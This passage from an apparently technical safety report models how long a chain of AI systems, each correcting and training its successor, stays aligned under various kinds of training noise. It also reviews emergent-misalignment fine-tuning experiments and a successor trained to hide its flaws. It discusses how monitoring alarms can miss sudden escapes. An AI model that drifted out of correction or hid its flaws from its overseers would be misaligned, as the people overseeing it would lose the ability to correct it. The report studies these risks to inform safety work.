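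xₙ = uₙ + a·uₙ₋₁ + a²·uₙ₋₂ + … + aⁿ⁻¹·u₁.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the square of a weighted sum is at most the sum of the squared weights times the sum of the squared terms. To reach the edge, xₙ must be at least R, so the cost must be at least

R²(1 − a²)/(1 − a²ⁿ).

Klebaner and Liptser (1996), in *Large Deviations for Past-Dependent Recursions*, used this argument and showed that a lineage can achieve the minimum, by making each error proportional to its weight in the sum. With a = 0.8 and R = 1, leaving in a single generation costs 1. Leaving in two costs 0.61, in three 0.49, in five 0.40 and in ten 0.364. Taking more time helps less and less, and the cost approaches

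Q = R²(1 − a²) = 0.36.

The chance of an escape during any given stretch of generations is then roughly e^(−Q/2σ²), and the expected lifetime is roughly the inverse of that:

ln T ≈ Q/(2σ²).

Since s² = σ²/(1 − a²), the exponent is also half the square of R/s, in agreement with the earlier result.

The calculation also gives the most likely escape path. The alignment error climbs through 0.41, 0.51, 0.64 and 0.8 to 1, which reverses the path a lineage would follow if it started at the edge and received no noise. The last generation before the exit adds an error of 0.36, the one before it 0.288, and earlier ones 0.230, 0.184 and so on. In the step from 0.64 to 0.8, for instance, correction alone would reduce the error to 0.512, so the noise has to supply the remaining 0.288.

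At σ = 0.1, the last five errors on this route are 1.5, 1.8, 2.3, 2.9 and 3.6 times the noise scale. Even the largest is not extraordinary alone, since a normal variable exceeds 3.6 standard deviations in a given direction about once in 6,300 draws. Escaping from the centre in one step would take an error of ten times the noise scale. If that were the only way out, the expected lifetime would be around 10²³ generations instead of 530 million.

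Nearly 90% of the large-deviation action accumulates in the last five generations. Five generations before a typical escape, the alignment error is only 0.33, or two stationary standard deviations, which is quite ordinary. Three generations before, it is about 0.5. The error does give warning of escape, as the basin model predicts, but an alarm set at 0.5 would be far from specific on its own. At σ = 0.1, a lineage spends 0.27% of its generations beyond that level, or about 1.4 million generations for each escape.

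The formula for Q also implies a limit to what stronger correction can achieve. Correction reduces the error that a system inherits but not the error that its own training adds. Even if each generation removed all of the inherited error (a = 0), the depth would rise only to R², and the expected lifetime at σ = 0.2 would be about 1.7 million generations. Keeping a at 0.8 and halving the noise to σ = 0.1 gives 530 million.

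### The theorem and the missing factor

In one dimension, Jung's theorem states that σ² ln T approaches R²(1 − a²)/2 as σ goes to zero. It concerns the discrete-time map, so it applies to generations directly. Klebaner and Liptser had proved that the limit can be no higher than this, and B. Ruths proved in 2008 that it can be no lower. Jung extended both halves to errors that are lists of numbers and to processes that depend on several earlier generations. (Her introduction leaves out the 2 in the formula, but the theorem and its proof include it. Without it, the estimated lifetime would be squared.)

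The proofs of the two halves work differently. The upper limit on T applies the earlier block argument to the chance of the cheapest route. The lower limit doesn't need a route. The alignment error of a lineage that starts at the centre is normal with a spread of at most s, and from this Jung derives a bound on the chance of escape within n generations:

2n·e^(−Q/2σ²).

This bound holds at every noise level, not only in the limit. For 1,000 generations at σ = 0.1, it is about 1 in 33,000.

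The exponential alone gives much shorter lifetimes than the earlier table:

| Noise scale σ | Q/(2σ²) | e^(Q/2σ²) | Estimated T from the earlier table | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.5 | 90 | 560 | 6.2 |
| 0.15 | 8 | 3,000 | 19,000 | 6.4 |
| 0.1 | 18 | 66 million | 530 million | 8.1 |

The two columns are consistent because the theorem fixes only the limit of σ² ln T as σ² goes to zero. Multiplying T by eight adds 2.1σ² to that quantity, which vanishes in the limit. A factor like this in front of the exponential is called a prefactor, and most of it here comes from the tail of the normal distribution. The chance that a normal variable lies more than R/s standard deviations from its mean is close to e^(−(R/s)²/2) divided by 1.25·R/s, so T should be about 1.25·(R/s)·e^((R/s)²/2). That gives prefactors of 3.8, 5.0 and 7.5 for the three rows. The rest comes mainly from the clustering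 of excursions, which matters most at σ = 0.2.

Jung's own simulations show a similar gap. She ran a two-component process 100 times at each noise level and compared ε² ln T with its theoretical limit of 0.0334, where ε is her noise scale. At ε = 0.12 the runs lasted 84 steps on average, which gives 0.0639. At ε = 0.05 they lasted about 6 million steps, which gives 0.0389. The values approach the limit slowly, and the exponential alone would have predicted only about 10 steps at ε = 0.12 and 630,000 at ε = 0.05.

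Changes affect the lifetime much more through the exponent than through the prefactor. Halving σ from 0.2 to 0.1 quadruples the exponent from 4.5 to 18, which raises the exponential from about 90 to about 66 million, while the prefactor at most doubles. Even a modest error in σ can therefore make developers greatly overestimate the lifetime. If σ is 0.11 when they believe it is 0.1, the exponent is 14.9 instead of 18, and the exponential is 23 times smaller.

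### Landscapes in continuous time

The oldest results on escape treat time as continuous. In the late nineteenth century, Jacobus van 't Hoff proposed a law for the speed of chemical reactions in which molecules must cross an energy barrier, and Svante Arrhenius later justified it on physical grounds. Under this law, the time to cross grows exponentially with the height of the barrier divided by the strength of the noise. *Kramers' law* (Berglund, 2011) reviews how mathematicians turned the law into theorems.

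Around 1970 Alexander Wentzell and Mark Freidlin proved the exponential part for a general class of continuous-time processes. They defined the action of a path as half the integral, over time, of the squared difference between the path's velocity and the velocity that the pull alone would give it. The quasipotential of a point is the lowest action needed to reach it from the attractor in any amount of time. They showed that the logarithm of the expected exit time is, to leading order, the lowest quasipotential on the edge divided by σ². Because the action includes a factor of one half, this lowest value is Q/2 in the continuous-time setting, so the exponent is again Q/(2σ²).

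The proof again divides time into blocks, each with a chance of escape of about e^(−Q/2σ²). Martin Day proved in 1983 that the distribution of the exit time, divided by its mean, becomes exponential as the noise vanishes. Freidlin and Wentzell also showed that if one point on the edge is easier to reach than all the others, nearly all escapes happen close to it.

Yuri Kifer proved a discrete-time version for processes confined to a bounded space. A linear map with normal noise isn't confined, so Klebaner and Liptser proved that case separately.

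Neither version determines the prefactor. For that one needs a more detailed picture, in which the pull comes from the slope of a landscape. Let V(x) be a height such that its slope at x equals the correction, x − f(x). The attractor is then the bottom of a valley, and a smooth edge is the top of a ridge. In one dimension such a landscape always exists. Henry Eyring in 1935 and Hendrik Kramers in 1940 arrived at the formula now known as Kramers' law. In the report's notation, with one generation as the unit of time, it is

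T ≈ 2π/√(V″(valley)·|V″(ridge)|) × e^(2ΔV/σ²).

Here ΔV is the height of the ridge above the valley, and V″ is the curvature of the landscape, which measures how sharply it bends. Escape takes longer when the valley floor or ridge top is flat. In several dimensions, a broad pass shortens the escape time because it leaves more ways through.

In one dimension, the expected escape time can be written exactly as an integral, and approximating that integral for small noise gives Kramers' law. Proving the law in several dimensions took much longer. Berglund dates the first full proof to 2004, by Bovier, Eckhoff, Gayrard and Klein, who treated the expected time like a quantity in electrostatics and estimated it from the capacity of a capacitor. Kramers' law has since been used well outside chemistry, including in measurements of how neural networks move between solutions during training.

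### A basin whose pull fades at the edge

The linear basin keeps its pull at full strength right up to the edge. A smoother rule is

f(x) = x − cx(1 − x²/b²),

where c is the share of error removed near the centre and b is the distance to the edge. With c = 0.2 and b = 1 this is the rule 0.8x + 0.2x³ from the earlier discussion of weak edges. The correction peaks at an error of 0.58 and then declines to zero at the edge.

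The corresponding landscape is V(x) = cx²/2 − cx⁴/(4b²), which rises from zero at the centre to cb²/4 at the edge. With the values above, the ridge is 0.05 high. At σ = 0.1 the exponent is therefore 2 × 0.05/0.01 = 10. The curvatures are 0.2 in the valley and 0.4 at the ridge, which makes the prefactor 2π/√0.08, or 22.2. Multiplied by e¹⁰, this gives 489,000 generations for an escape over one particular edge. The basin has two edges, and the total escape rate is the sum of the rates over the separate exits, as *A comparative study of stochastic resonance for a model with two pathways* (2018) explains. Two equal exits halve the time, so

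T ≈ 245,000 generations.

The linear basin has the same width, noise and central slope, but its exponent is 18 and its expected lifetime is 530 million generations, about two thousand times as long.

Kramers' figure is the expected time until the lineage has crossed the edge of the basin and begun to move away on the far side. A lineage exactly at the edge is about as likely to return as to be lost, so in continuous time it takes about half as long to first reach the edge, some 120,000 generations. Generations are discrete jumps, so a lineage that crosses the edge usually lands slightly past it, where a return is less likely. If the count stops at the first error above 1, the expected lifetime therefore falls between the two figures.

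Kramers' law assumes continuous time, so its exponent needs checking for a process that removes a fifth of the error in a single step. Demaeyer and Gaspard (2013), in *Trace formula for activated escape in noisy maps*, studied discrete-time maps in which the edge of the basin is an unstable fixed point. They used path-integral methods from physics to derive an escape rate with the same general form, a prefactor times an exponential. The exponent depends on the action of the most likely escape route. Along that route, each random error equals the next one multiplied by the slope of f at the point between them. Applying this rule from the centre of the curved basin to its edge gives an action of 0.199, compared with 0.2 from the continuous-time formula. The exponent therefore stays at about 10 when time is counted in discrete generations.

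By the same rule, the added errors grow from one generation to the next while the lineage's error is below 0.58, where the slope of f is below 1, and shrink once it is above 0.58, where the slope is above 1. The escape route contains about eight consecutive generations with added errors between 0.11 and 0.15 in the same direction, and smaller ones before and after. At σ = 0.1, the largest is about 1.5 times the noise scale, and roughly one generation in sixteen exceeds that in a given direction by chance. A lineage can therefore leave this basin without any single generation looking unusual on its own. In the linear basin, the last step of the typical escape is 3.6 noise scales and would stand out.

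Developers who estimated the pull from everyday data would be unlikely to notice the difference between the two basins. At σ = 0.1 most systems have errors below 0.33, and at an error of 0.17 the curved rule leaves 80.6% of the error after one generation, while the linear rule leaves 80%. A straight line fitted to many pairs of predecessor and successor from the curved basin would have a slope of about 0.82. Developers who knew that the edge was at 1 and assumed that the line continued to it would predict a lifetime of roughly 100 million generations. This is several hundred times too long, because the retention of error near the centre is very weak evidence about the part of the basin that determines how often systems escape.

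When the pull weakens with distance, this bias makes escape look harder than it is. Högnäs and Jung proved that if two increasing maps both pull toward the centre and one leaves at least as much error as the other everywhere, then escape under that map requires no more noise. They also studied the Ricker model from population biology, in which crowding limits growth. With a growth parameter of 0.6, the true map gives an upper limit of about 0.055 for σ² ln T, while a straight line with the slope at the centre gives 0.0672. At a noise scale of 0.05, that gap lowers the exponential bound on the lifetime by a factor of about 130. With a parameter of 1.5 and a slightly wider interval, the two limits are almost equal, at 0.09 and 0.094, so a linear approximation is sometimes good enough, but one has to know the shape of the map to tell.

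The pull might also strengthen with distance, for instance because large alignment errors are easier to see. Whether this helps can depend on whether the stronger correction reaches errors of moderate size. Högnäs and Jung considered a map that follows the line ax up to an error of c and is flat beyond it, so any larger error leads to the same expected error in the next generation as an error of c. With a = 0.8 and c = 0.8, a system with an error of 0.95 has a successor with an expected error of 0.64 instead of 0.76. The depth is still 0.36, however, because the most likely escape route jumps from 0.8 to 1 in its last generation and never enters the region where the correction is stronger. If the flat part starts at 0.5, the depth rises to 0.45 and the exponent at σ = 0.1 rises from 18 to 22.5, which could lengthen the lifetime about ninetyfold.

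Noise that grows toward the edge, as in the earlier model of bias, makes the basin shallower. Klebaner and Liptser give the rate function for this case. It divides each added error by the local noise scale before squaring it, so an error of a given size contributes less where the noise is larger. With the linear pull and a noise scale that rises linearly from 0.1 at the centre to 0.2 at the edge, the exponent in the continuous-time approximation drops from 20 to 7.7, which shortens the lifetime by a factor of about 200,000. The lineage would spend most of its history near the centre, where the noise looks nearly as low as before.

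### Where the estimates fail

All of these estimates require a basin that is deep compared with the noise. In the curved basin at σ = 0.2, the exponent is only 2.5, so the exponential is 12. The prefactor, which was meant to be a refinement, is larger, at 22. Kramers' law gives about 135 generations in this case. That may be the right order of magnitude, but the approximations behind it require the lineage to spend nearly all its time close to the centre, and with so much noise it doesn't. Simulating the map is safer for shallow basins.

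The continuous-time formulas are inaccurate when steps are large. For the linear map with a = 0.8 and σ = 0.1, they give an exponent of 20 instead of the correct 18, which makes the exponential about seven times too large. With stronger correction, a = 0.5, they give 50 instead of 37.5, and the lifetime would be too long by a factor of more than 200,000. *Noise-induced escape from bifurcating attractors* (Demaeyer and Gaspard, 2009) justifies replacing a map with a continuous flow near a bifurcation, a point at which the map's attractor changes character, because the dynamics there are slow. The curved basin with c = 0.2 is slow enough, as its minimum action of 0.199 shows. A lineage in which each generation removed most of the inherited error would need the discrete-time calculation.

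The prefactor can also be wrong even when the exponent is right. Berglund points out that if the landscape has zero curvature at the ridge or in the valley, Kramers' formula gives a prefactor of zero or infinity, and the true value depends on finer details of the shape. An alignment basin could well have an almost flat ridge, because its pull may fade gradually toward the edge. The resulting error is usually small compared with the uncertainty about σ.

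The most important assumption is that the noise is normal. The most likely escape consists of many small errors only because, under normal noise, the negative logarithm of an error's probability grows with the square of its size. Klebaner and Liptser also treat noise built from Poisson variables, which count random events such as accidents. Under that noise, the negative logarithm grows in proportion to the error's size. Several small errors are then no more likely than one large error of the same total size, and the pull shrinks the effect of the earlier ones. For a linear or similar pull, Högnäs and Jung find that the most likely escape under this noise takes a single generation.

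## Escape in a single bad generation: heavy-tailed noise, rare accidents and unreliable correction

If noise is normally distributed, escape is most likely to be gradual, but training failures may not follow that distribution. A bug in the grading code, a contaminated dataset or a reward function that reinforces cheating could make one successor far worse than any system before it. If such failures are even slightly common, they largely determine the expected lifetime, and the strength of the pull back toward alignment matters much less.

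### The 1/p ceiling

Suppose that each generation receives its usual normal error and also has a chance p of an accident that puts the successor outside the basin, wherever its predecessor was. If h is the hazard from normal noise alone, the total hazard is very close to h + p, so

T ≈ 1/(h + p).

No lineage can survive a generation with a probability above 1 − p, so T can never exceed 1/p. The running example, with a = 0.8 and R = 1, gives these lifetimes:

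| Noise scale σ | No accidents | p = 0.000001 | p = 0.001 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 560 | 560 | 360 | 85 |
| 0.15 | 19,000 | 19,000 | 950 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 530 million | 1 million | 1,000 | 100 |

At σ = 0.1, a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident in each generation cuts the expected lifetime from 530 million generations to 1,000. Strengthening the pull or further reducing the noise would then barely lengthen the lifetime, because both affect only h. Clark's compounding argument applies here too, with p as the loss per generation, even though the basin works well against ordinary errors.

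Accidents become the main cause of failure once p is larger than h. At σ = 0.2 that takes more than one accident in 560 generations, but at σ = 0.1 anything above one in 530 million is enough. So the better a lineage copes with ordinary noise, the rarer the accidents that can limit its lifetime. The enormous lifetimes in the normal-noise table therefore hold only if accidents are rarer than anyone could plausibly check.

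Correction does help against accidents that stop short of the edge. Suppose that at σ = 0.1 an accident adds an error of 0.6 in a random direction, again with probability 0.001. The lineage is then 0.4 from the edge, and normal noise or a second accident carries it over in about one case in a hundred, so the expected lifetime is about 100,000 generations. Strengthening the correction from a = 0.8 to a = 0.5 raises this to nearly 3 million, because the lineage recovers sooner and ordinary errors build up less.

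### Power-law errors

A model with a fixed accident probability describes ordinary errors and disasters separately. Heavy-tailed noise covers both with one distribution, in which very large errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution with the same spread. In the power-law case, the chance of an error larger than u falls in proportion to u⁻ʳ. With r = 3, for example, an error larger than 2u is one-eighth as likely as an error larger than u.

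The Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom is bell-shaped and has r = 3. If we scale it to a standard deviation of σ = 0.1, 95% of its errors lie within 1.84σ of zero, a slightly narrower range than the 1.96σ of a normal distribution. But an error of 10σ, large enough to cause escape from the centre of the basin in one generation, occurs about once in 2,400 draws, compared with about once in 10²³ under normal noise.

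Leaving is easier from anywhere else in the basin, so the expected lifetime is at most 2,400 generations. Allowing for the lineage's ordinary wandering around the centre lowers the estimate to roughly 2,100. The same upper limit at other noise scales shows how slowly the lifetime grows as the noise shrinks:

| Noise scale σ | T under normal noise | T under Student-t noise is at most |
|---|---|---|
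| 0.2 | 560 | 310 |
| 0.15 | 19,000 | 720 |
| 0.1 | 530 million | 2,400 |
| 0.05 | 3 × 10³² | 19,000 |

Halving σ from 0.1 to 0.05 multiplies the limit by only about eight. Correction that removed all inherited error in every generation would raise T only from about 2,100 to 2,400.

A developer often couldn't tell from data on ordinary generations which row of the table applies. In a hundred generations, Student-t noise has about a 46% chance of producing at least one error beyond 4σ, compared with 0.6% for normal noise. A developer who saw such an error would have good reason to doubt the normal model, but even with Student-t noise, a hundred generations would contain no such error more than half the time. A later section covers experiments on training noise, which provide only indirect evidence on this question.

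*First exit times of solutions of non-linear stochastic differential equations* (Imkeller and Pavlyukevich, 2004) gives the general result for power-law noise. It works in continuous time and combines Brownian motion (the continuous version of normal noise) with Lévy noise, which also makes sudden jumps. Climate research motivated the work. Greenland ice cores record abrupt warmings of 5–10°C within a few decades during the last glacial period, and an analysis of the data had found jump noise with a tail exponent of about 1.75.

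Their argument separates the large jumps from everything else. Let ε be the strength of the noise. When ε is small, the average wait between large jumps grows as a power of 1/ε, while the time that the system needs to return near its attractor grows only as the logarithm of 1/ε. The system has therefore almost always recovered by the time the next large jump arrives. Each jump is a fresh attempt from near the centre, and it either clears the edge or fails. The small jumps and the Brownian part hardly affect the outcome. If the edges lie at distances R₁ and R₂ on either side, the expected exit time for small ε is

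T ≈ r / [εʳ × (R₁⁻ʳ + R₂⁻ʳ)].

The formula holds for r between 0 and 2. Such noise has no finite standard deviation, so ε sets its scale instead of σ. When the edges are equally distant, the lifetime grows as (R/ε)ʳ, whereas under normal noise it depends exponentially on the square of the corresponding ratio.

The formula no longer depends on the height of the landscape between the centre and the edge. Imkeller and Pavlyukevich describe the system under Brownian noise as climbing the landscape, while a large jump only has to cover the horizontal distance. The shape of the pull therefore matters little for a lineage under power-law noise, where replacing the linear basin with one whose pull fades at the edge affects only the minority of escapes that start well away from the centre. Under normal noise at σ = 0.1, the same replacement cut T by a factor of about 2,000.

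Heavy tails also change which edge a lineage is likely to cross. Suppose one edge is twice as far away as the other, with a linear pull on both sides. When normally distributed noise is small enough, nearly every escape crosses the nearer edge. For heavy-tailed noise with r = 1.5, the formula assigns 26% of escapes to the farther edge. Developers who closely guarded the nearest edge of the basin could therefore still lose a substantial share of lineages elsewhere.

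### Tails in between

Laplace noise, whose density falls exponentially on each side of zero, is one of many distributions between the normal and power-law cases. With the same pull and the same standard deviation, σ = 0.1, the expected lifetime T is about 530 million generations for normal noise, 150,000 for Laplace noise and 2,100 for power-law noise.

Imkeller, Pavlyukevich and Wetzel (2007), in *First exit times for Lévy-driven diffusions with exponentially light jumps*, studied jumps whose chance of exceeding size u falls roughly as e^(−u^q). They found that the most likely way to exit the basin changes sharply at q = 1. The jumps must add up to the distance to the edge, and the most probable combination minimises the sum of their sizes, each raised to the power q. When q is below 1, splitting a jump into smaller ones raises that sum, so the most likely exit is a single large jump. When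 q is above 1, splitting lowers the sum, so the most likely exit takes several smaller jumps.

The same minimisation applies to a lineage, but with the pull acting between generations. For q above 1, the cheapest route out of a linear basin costs

R^q × (1 − a^(q/(q−1)))^(q−1),

where the cost is the sum of the errors' sizes raised to the power q. With q = 2 this is the basin depth for normal noise, 0.36. Leaving in one generation would cost 1, so accumulating errors saves 64% of the cost. With q = 1.5 it saves 30%, with q = 1.1 about 1%, and at q = 1 or below it saves nothing. The move from gradual escape to sudden escape is therefore fairly smooth in a lineage with a = 0.8.

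Imkeller and colleagues found that in continuous time, shrinking the jumps never produces the exponential law of Brownian noise, even if the jumps have thinner tails than a normal distribution. This is because several jumps can arrive before the pull has time to act. A lineage doesn't have this problem if each generation draws only one error. But a single generation may involve many rounds of training, and several things could go wrong before anyone corrects them, so what counts as a generation matters here too.

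*An intermediate regime for exit phenomena driven by non-Gaussian Lévy noises* (Yang and Duan, 2008) finds that the exit time grows as |ln ε|/εʳ when the jumps have a power-law tail divided by a slowly growing logarithm. The factor |ln ε| multiplies the power-law time by 2.3 at ε = 0.1 and by 4.6 at ε = 0.01, so slightly thinning the tail leaves the lifetime much closer to the power-law result than to the exponential one.

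A firm limit on the size of each step has a larger effect. *First-Exit Time Analysis for Truncated Heavy-Tailed Dynamical Systems* (Wang and Rhee, 2026) studies a discrete-time process that has noise with a power-law tail but cannot move more than b in one step. When the pull always points toward the centre, escape takes at least R/b large jumps, rounded up. With R = 1, that is two jumps if b is 0.6 and three if b is 0.4. Each extra jump multiplies the expected exit time by another power of the inverse noise scale, so that time rises in steps as b shrinks. Wang and Rhee call this the catastrophe principle, because a few very large shocks cause the exit while the rest of the process behaves normally. They contrast it with the conspiracy principle of light-tailed noise, in which the whole path bends toward the edge.

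Their count assumes that large jumps can follow each other before the pull has much effect. In the running example, the pull removes a fifth of the error every generation. Three shocks of 0.4 in a row bring the error to 0.4, 0.72 and then 0.976, so escape still requires a fourth shock or a small outward push from ordinary noise.

Wang and Rhee had in mind gradient clipping, a common technique that limits how far a neural network's weights can move in one update. A lineage would need a cap on the alignment error itself. Clipping does not provide one, because a generation can contain an enormous number of updates and a small movement in the weights may cause a large change in conduct.

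### When correction sometimes makes things worse

So far the pull has been the same in every generation, but the quality of correction could vary. One system might find and repair most of its predecessor's flaws, while another might misdiagnose them and train its successor to hide them. To model this, let the contraction factor be a random number A, drawn afresh each generation:

next x = Ax + σz.

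The noise z is still normal. Suppose the correction halves the inherited error (A = 0.5) with probability 0.9 and doubles it (A = 2) with probability 0.1. The average of A is 0.65, which looks better than the fixed 0.8 of the running example. At σ = 0.1 the stationary spread is 0.163, compared with 0.167 for the running example. By Jung's theorem, the growth rate of the lifetime depends only on R/s when the contraction factor is fixed. Judged by that ratio, the two lineages would appear about equally safe.

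In fact, the random one lasts about 1,000 generations on average and the fixed one 530 million. Harry Kesten discovered the reason in 1973. If E stands for an average over the possible values of A, the stationary error has a power-law tail whose exponent κ satisfies

E(A^κ) = 1.

*Implicit renewal theory in the arithmetic case* (Kevei, 2016) recounts how Grincevičius rediscovered the result and Charles Goldie extended his method to more general equations. The heavy tail comes from repeated multiplication, so the noise doesn't have to be heavy-tailed itself, as *Large deviations for solutions to stochastic recurrence equations under Kesten's condition* (2013) points out.

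In the example, the condition becomes

0.9 × 2^(−κ) + 0.1 × 2^κ = 1,

which gives 2^κ = 9, so κ = log₂ 9, or about 3.17. Doubling the distance to the edge therefore makes an error of that size only nine times as rare. A simple betting argument gives the same number. For the error to grow by one more factor of two, doublings must at some point outnumber halvings by one. For a walk that steps up with probability 0.1 and down with probability 0.9, the chance of ever getting one step above its starting point is 0.1/0.9, or one in nine.

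The standard version of Kesten's result excludes this example because the contraction factors, 2 and 0.5, are powers of the same number, but Kevei's theorem covers it. The tail here has a ripple that repeats each time the distance doubles. The ripple affects the chance of exceeding intermediate distances, but each doubling still divides that chance by nine in the limit.

Converting the tail probability into a lifetime again requires a correction for clustering. If the equation still applied outside the basin, the lineage would be outside in about one generation in 740. *Some aspects of extreme value theory under serial dependence* (2007) describes the extremal index, which is typically one divided by the average size of a cluster of extreme values, and credits de Haan and colleagues with calculating it for equations of this kind in 1989. Here the index is 0.71, so the lifetime is 740/0.71,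 or about 1,000 generations. Halving the noise to σ = 0.05 would extend this only about ninefold.

A correction that sometimes has no effect is much less dangerous than one that sometimes amplifies the error. Suppose A is occasionally 1 but never higher, so a bad generation leaves the inherited error unchanged. *A note on the Kesten–Grincevičius–Goldie theorem* (2015) cites a result by Goldie and Grübel that large errors are then exponentially rare, so the tail is no longer a power law. Amplification is also less dangerous when it happens less often. If A were 2 in one generation in a hundred instead of one in ten, 2^κ would be 99, so doubling the distance to the edge would multiply the lifetime by about 99.

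The noise and the correction can both produce heavy tails in the stationary error, and the heavier tail determines the exponent. The same note reports Grey's result that the stationary error has the same tail exponent as power-law noise if random amplification alone would produce a thinner tail. In the example, amplification alone gives an exponent of 3.17, so Student-t noise with r = 3 would have a slightly heavier tail and would set the exponent.

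### How much warning each kind of escape gives

These mechanisms leave different records before a failure. With normal noise at σ = 0.1, the earlier alarm set at an error of 0.5 would nearly always go off before an escape from the linear basin, but would also raise a great many false alarms.

With Student-t noise at the same σ, the alarm would sound before about one in twenty escapes. In the other cases, the predecessor's error is ordinary and the successor is outside the basin. Monitoring the error more closely across generations wouldn't help much, because there is no trend to find. Developers would have to catch the bad successor before it took over the work (see the section on testing).

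Unreliable correction falls between the two. A typical escape needs about three doublings in a row, for instance from 0.13 to 0.26, 0.52 and then 1.04. The first two errors are within two stationary spreads of the centre and would attract no attention. The alarm would therefore usually give one generation of warning, but it would be quite informative. About one generation in ninety has an error above 0.5, and about a tenth of these lead straight to an escape.

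A long record without failures is also less reassuring when sudden jumps are possible. If escape requires errors to accumulate, a lineage whose errors have stayed below 0.3 is some evidence that its noise is small compared with the basin. But when a single accident can cause escape, the same record only puts an upper bound on how often accidents happen. A developer might therefore reasonably conclude from a steady history of small, well-corrected errors that the pull works, but learn little about the accident probability p.

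### Emergent misalignment as a large jump

Experiments show that one round of training can change a language model's behavior greatly and broadly. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, could make it behave badly on unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control in which the researchers presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course. Fine-tuning on it then largely failed to produce the broad misalignment, so the apparent intention behind the code seems to matter more than the code itself.

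The change can be large. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B, a language model with public weights, on risky financial data. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, and the average alignment score fell from 98.7 to 45.2. The model's score on MASK, a test of honesty, fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

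The researchers then tried to repair the model by steering it, which means adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity while it writes. They used a pattern associated with honesty, taken from the original, aligned model. Two versions of the method raised the honesty score to 79.4% and 74.6%, well above where it had started, but reduced the share of misaligned answers only to 24.2% and 20.8%. At least half of the broader misalignment remained, so developers who tracked only the honesty score would have wrongly thought the repair was complete.

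*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* offers an explanation for why such narrow training has such broad effects. In its experiments, fine-tuning on each of four unrelated domains drew on the same small set of directions in the model's internal activity, which were present before any fine-tuning. Removing these directions from the activity throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing them from the weight updates instead reduced it only to 26.6%. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned this way produced up to 45.4% misalignment, with stronger additions producing more.

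If this explanation is right, a small flaw in the training data could produce a large alignment error, because the successor already contains a direction along which a modest push affects many kinds of behaviour at once. The same experiments found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more domains increased broad misalignment, so a varied training set may not dilute the problem. Editing the weights afterwards did not remove the disposition, which suggests that some of these changes could outlast an attempt at correction. However, the successful intervention during training shows that prevention is sometimes possible.

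Chance in the training procedure may matter less than the choice of data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule for one narrow fine-tuning task, looking for runs that learned the task equally well but remained better aligned, and found no strong examples. They could also use the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. This limited evidence suggests that once harmful data has entered a run, repeating the run with a different schedule may give much the same result. The random part of the accident would then be whether the harmful data enters the run.

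### Why these experiments do not give p

Estimating p for a lineage requires knowing how often harmful data or rewards enter a generation's training, how often nobody notices, and how often the resulting successor is outside the basin. In these experiments the researchers supplied the harmful data themselves, so the results show what happens after it enters training and would be the same however often that happens in practice. If harmful data slipped unnoticed into one ordinary generation in 100 and a tenth of those generations left the basin, p would be 0.001. If it slipped into one in a million and the same fraction left, p would be 0.0000001, and the ceiling on T would rise from 1,000 generations to 10 million.

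The share of misaligned answers does not measure alignment error either, as the example of the frog-loving AI showed. A model that gives 40.7% misaligned answers might still accept retraining and help with it, which would put it inside the basin. A more relevant test would be to ask the altered model to build or correct a successor, but none of the figures above comes from such a test.

The scores are also uncertain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes earlier evidence that the measured rate changes substantially when different judges or thresholds are used to grade the same answers, and that the usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. Its new benchmark tests eight kinds of misaligned behaviour and compares each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one. The effect appears in many model families and sizes and with several fine-tuning methods,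 so the uncertainty is mostly about how large it is and why it generalises so broadly.

Estimating p directly would require counting accidents across ordinary generations, with no harmful data added on purpose. If n independent generations passed without an accident, the 95% upper limit on p would be about 3/n. Showing in this way that p is below 0.001 would take about 3,000 accident-free generations, three times the expected lifetime at p = 0.001.

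## Systematic error, persistent error and weakly corrected directions

In the running example at σ = 0.1, the exponent Q/(2σ²) is 18 and the expected lifetime is about 530 million generations. Besides normal noise, these figures assume that errors have no preferred direction, that each generation draws its error afresh, and that correction works equally well against every kind of misalignment. Real AI development probably breaks all three assumptions. Relaxing them one at a time gives much shorter lifetimes:

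| Change to the running example | Exponent | Expected lifetime in generations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 530 million |
| A constant bias of 0.05 per generation | 10.1 | 340,000 |
| Correlation of 0.5 between successive errors | 7.7 | 20,000 |
| One direction with a = 0.95 | 4.9 | 1,900 |

The exponents follow from Jung's theorem, with the distance to the edge measured from the resting point. The lifetimes are rough estimates that include the prefactor.

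### A constant push

Suppose the same grader scores every generation and slightly prefers confident answers to honest ones. Each successor then receives the same push, b, on top of its random error:

next x = 0.8x + b + σz.

With b = 0.05, the grader adds 0.05 to the error each generation, and correction removes a fifth of the existing error. The average error grows until these amounts balance at x = 0.25. In general the resting point is b/(1 − a), which here is five times the bias added per generation. Noise scatters the lineage around 0.25 with the same spread as before, 0.167. The nearer edge is now 4.5 spreads away instead of 6, and half of 4.5² is 10.1. Nearly all escapes cross the nearer edge, because the other is 7.5 spreads away.

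A bias of 0.1 moves the resting point to 0.5 and cuts the expected lifetime to about 1,100 generations. At 0.2, the resting point reaches the edge of the basin. At 0.25, a lineage that starts at the centre leaves in its eighth generation even without noise. Reducing the noise helps when the resting point is well inside the basin. For example, with a bias of 0.05, halving σ raises the exponent from 10.1 to 40.5. But reducing the noise doesn't move the resting point, so it can't prevent escape when the bias exceeds 0.2.

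Bias does more damage when correction weakens towards the edge of the basin. In the curved basin, f(x) = 0.8x + 0.2x³, correction can remove at most 0.077 per generation, and a bias of 0.05 offsets most of that. The resting point moves out to 0.27, while the point at which correction fails moves in from 1 to 0.84. The exponent in Kramers' law falls from 10 to about 2, which reduces the expected time before failure from 245,000 generations to a few hundred, though the formula is unreliable for such a shallow basin.

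Developers could easily miss a bias of this kind. If they measured errors from the lineage's usual behavior, they would find them scattered evenly around it with a spread of 0.167, and would conclude that both edges were six spreads away. To detect the bias, they would need a standard of alignment that did not come from the lineage.

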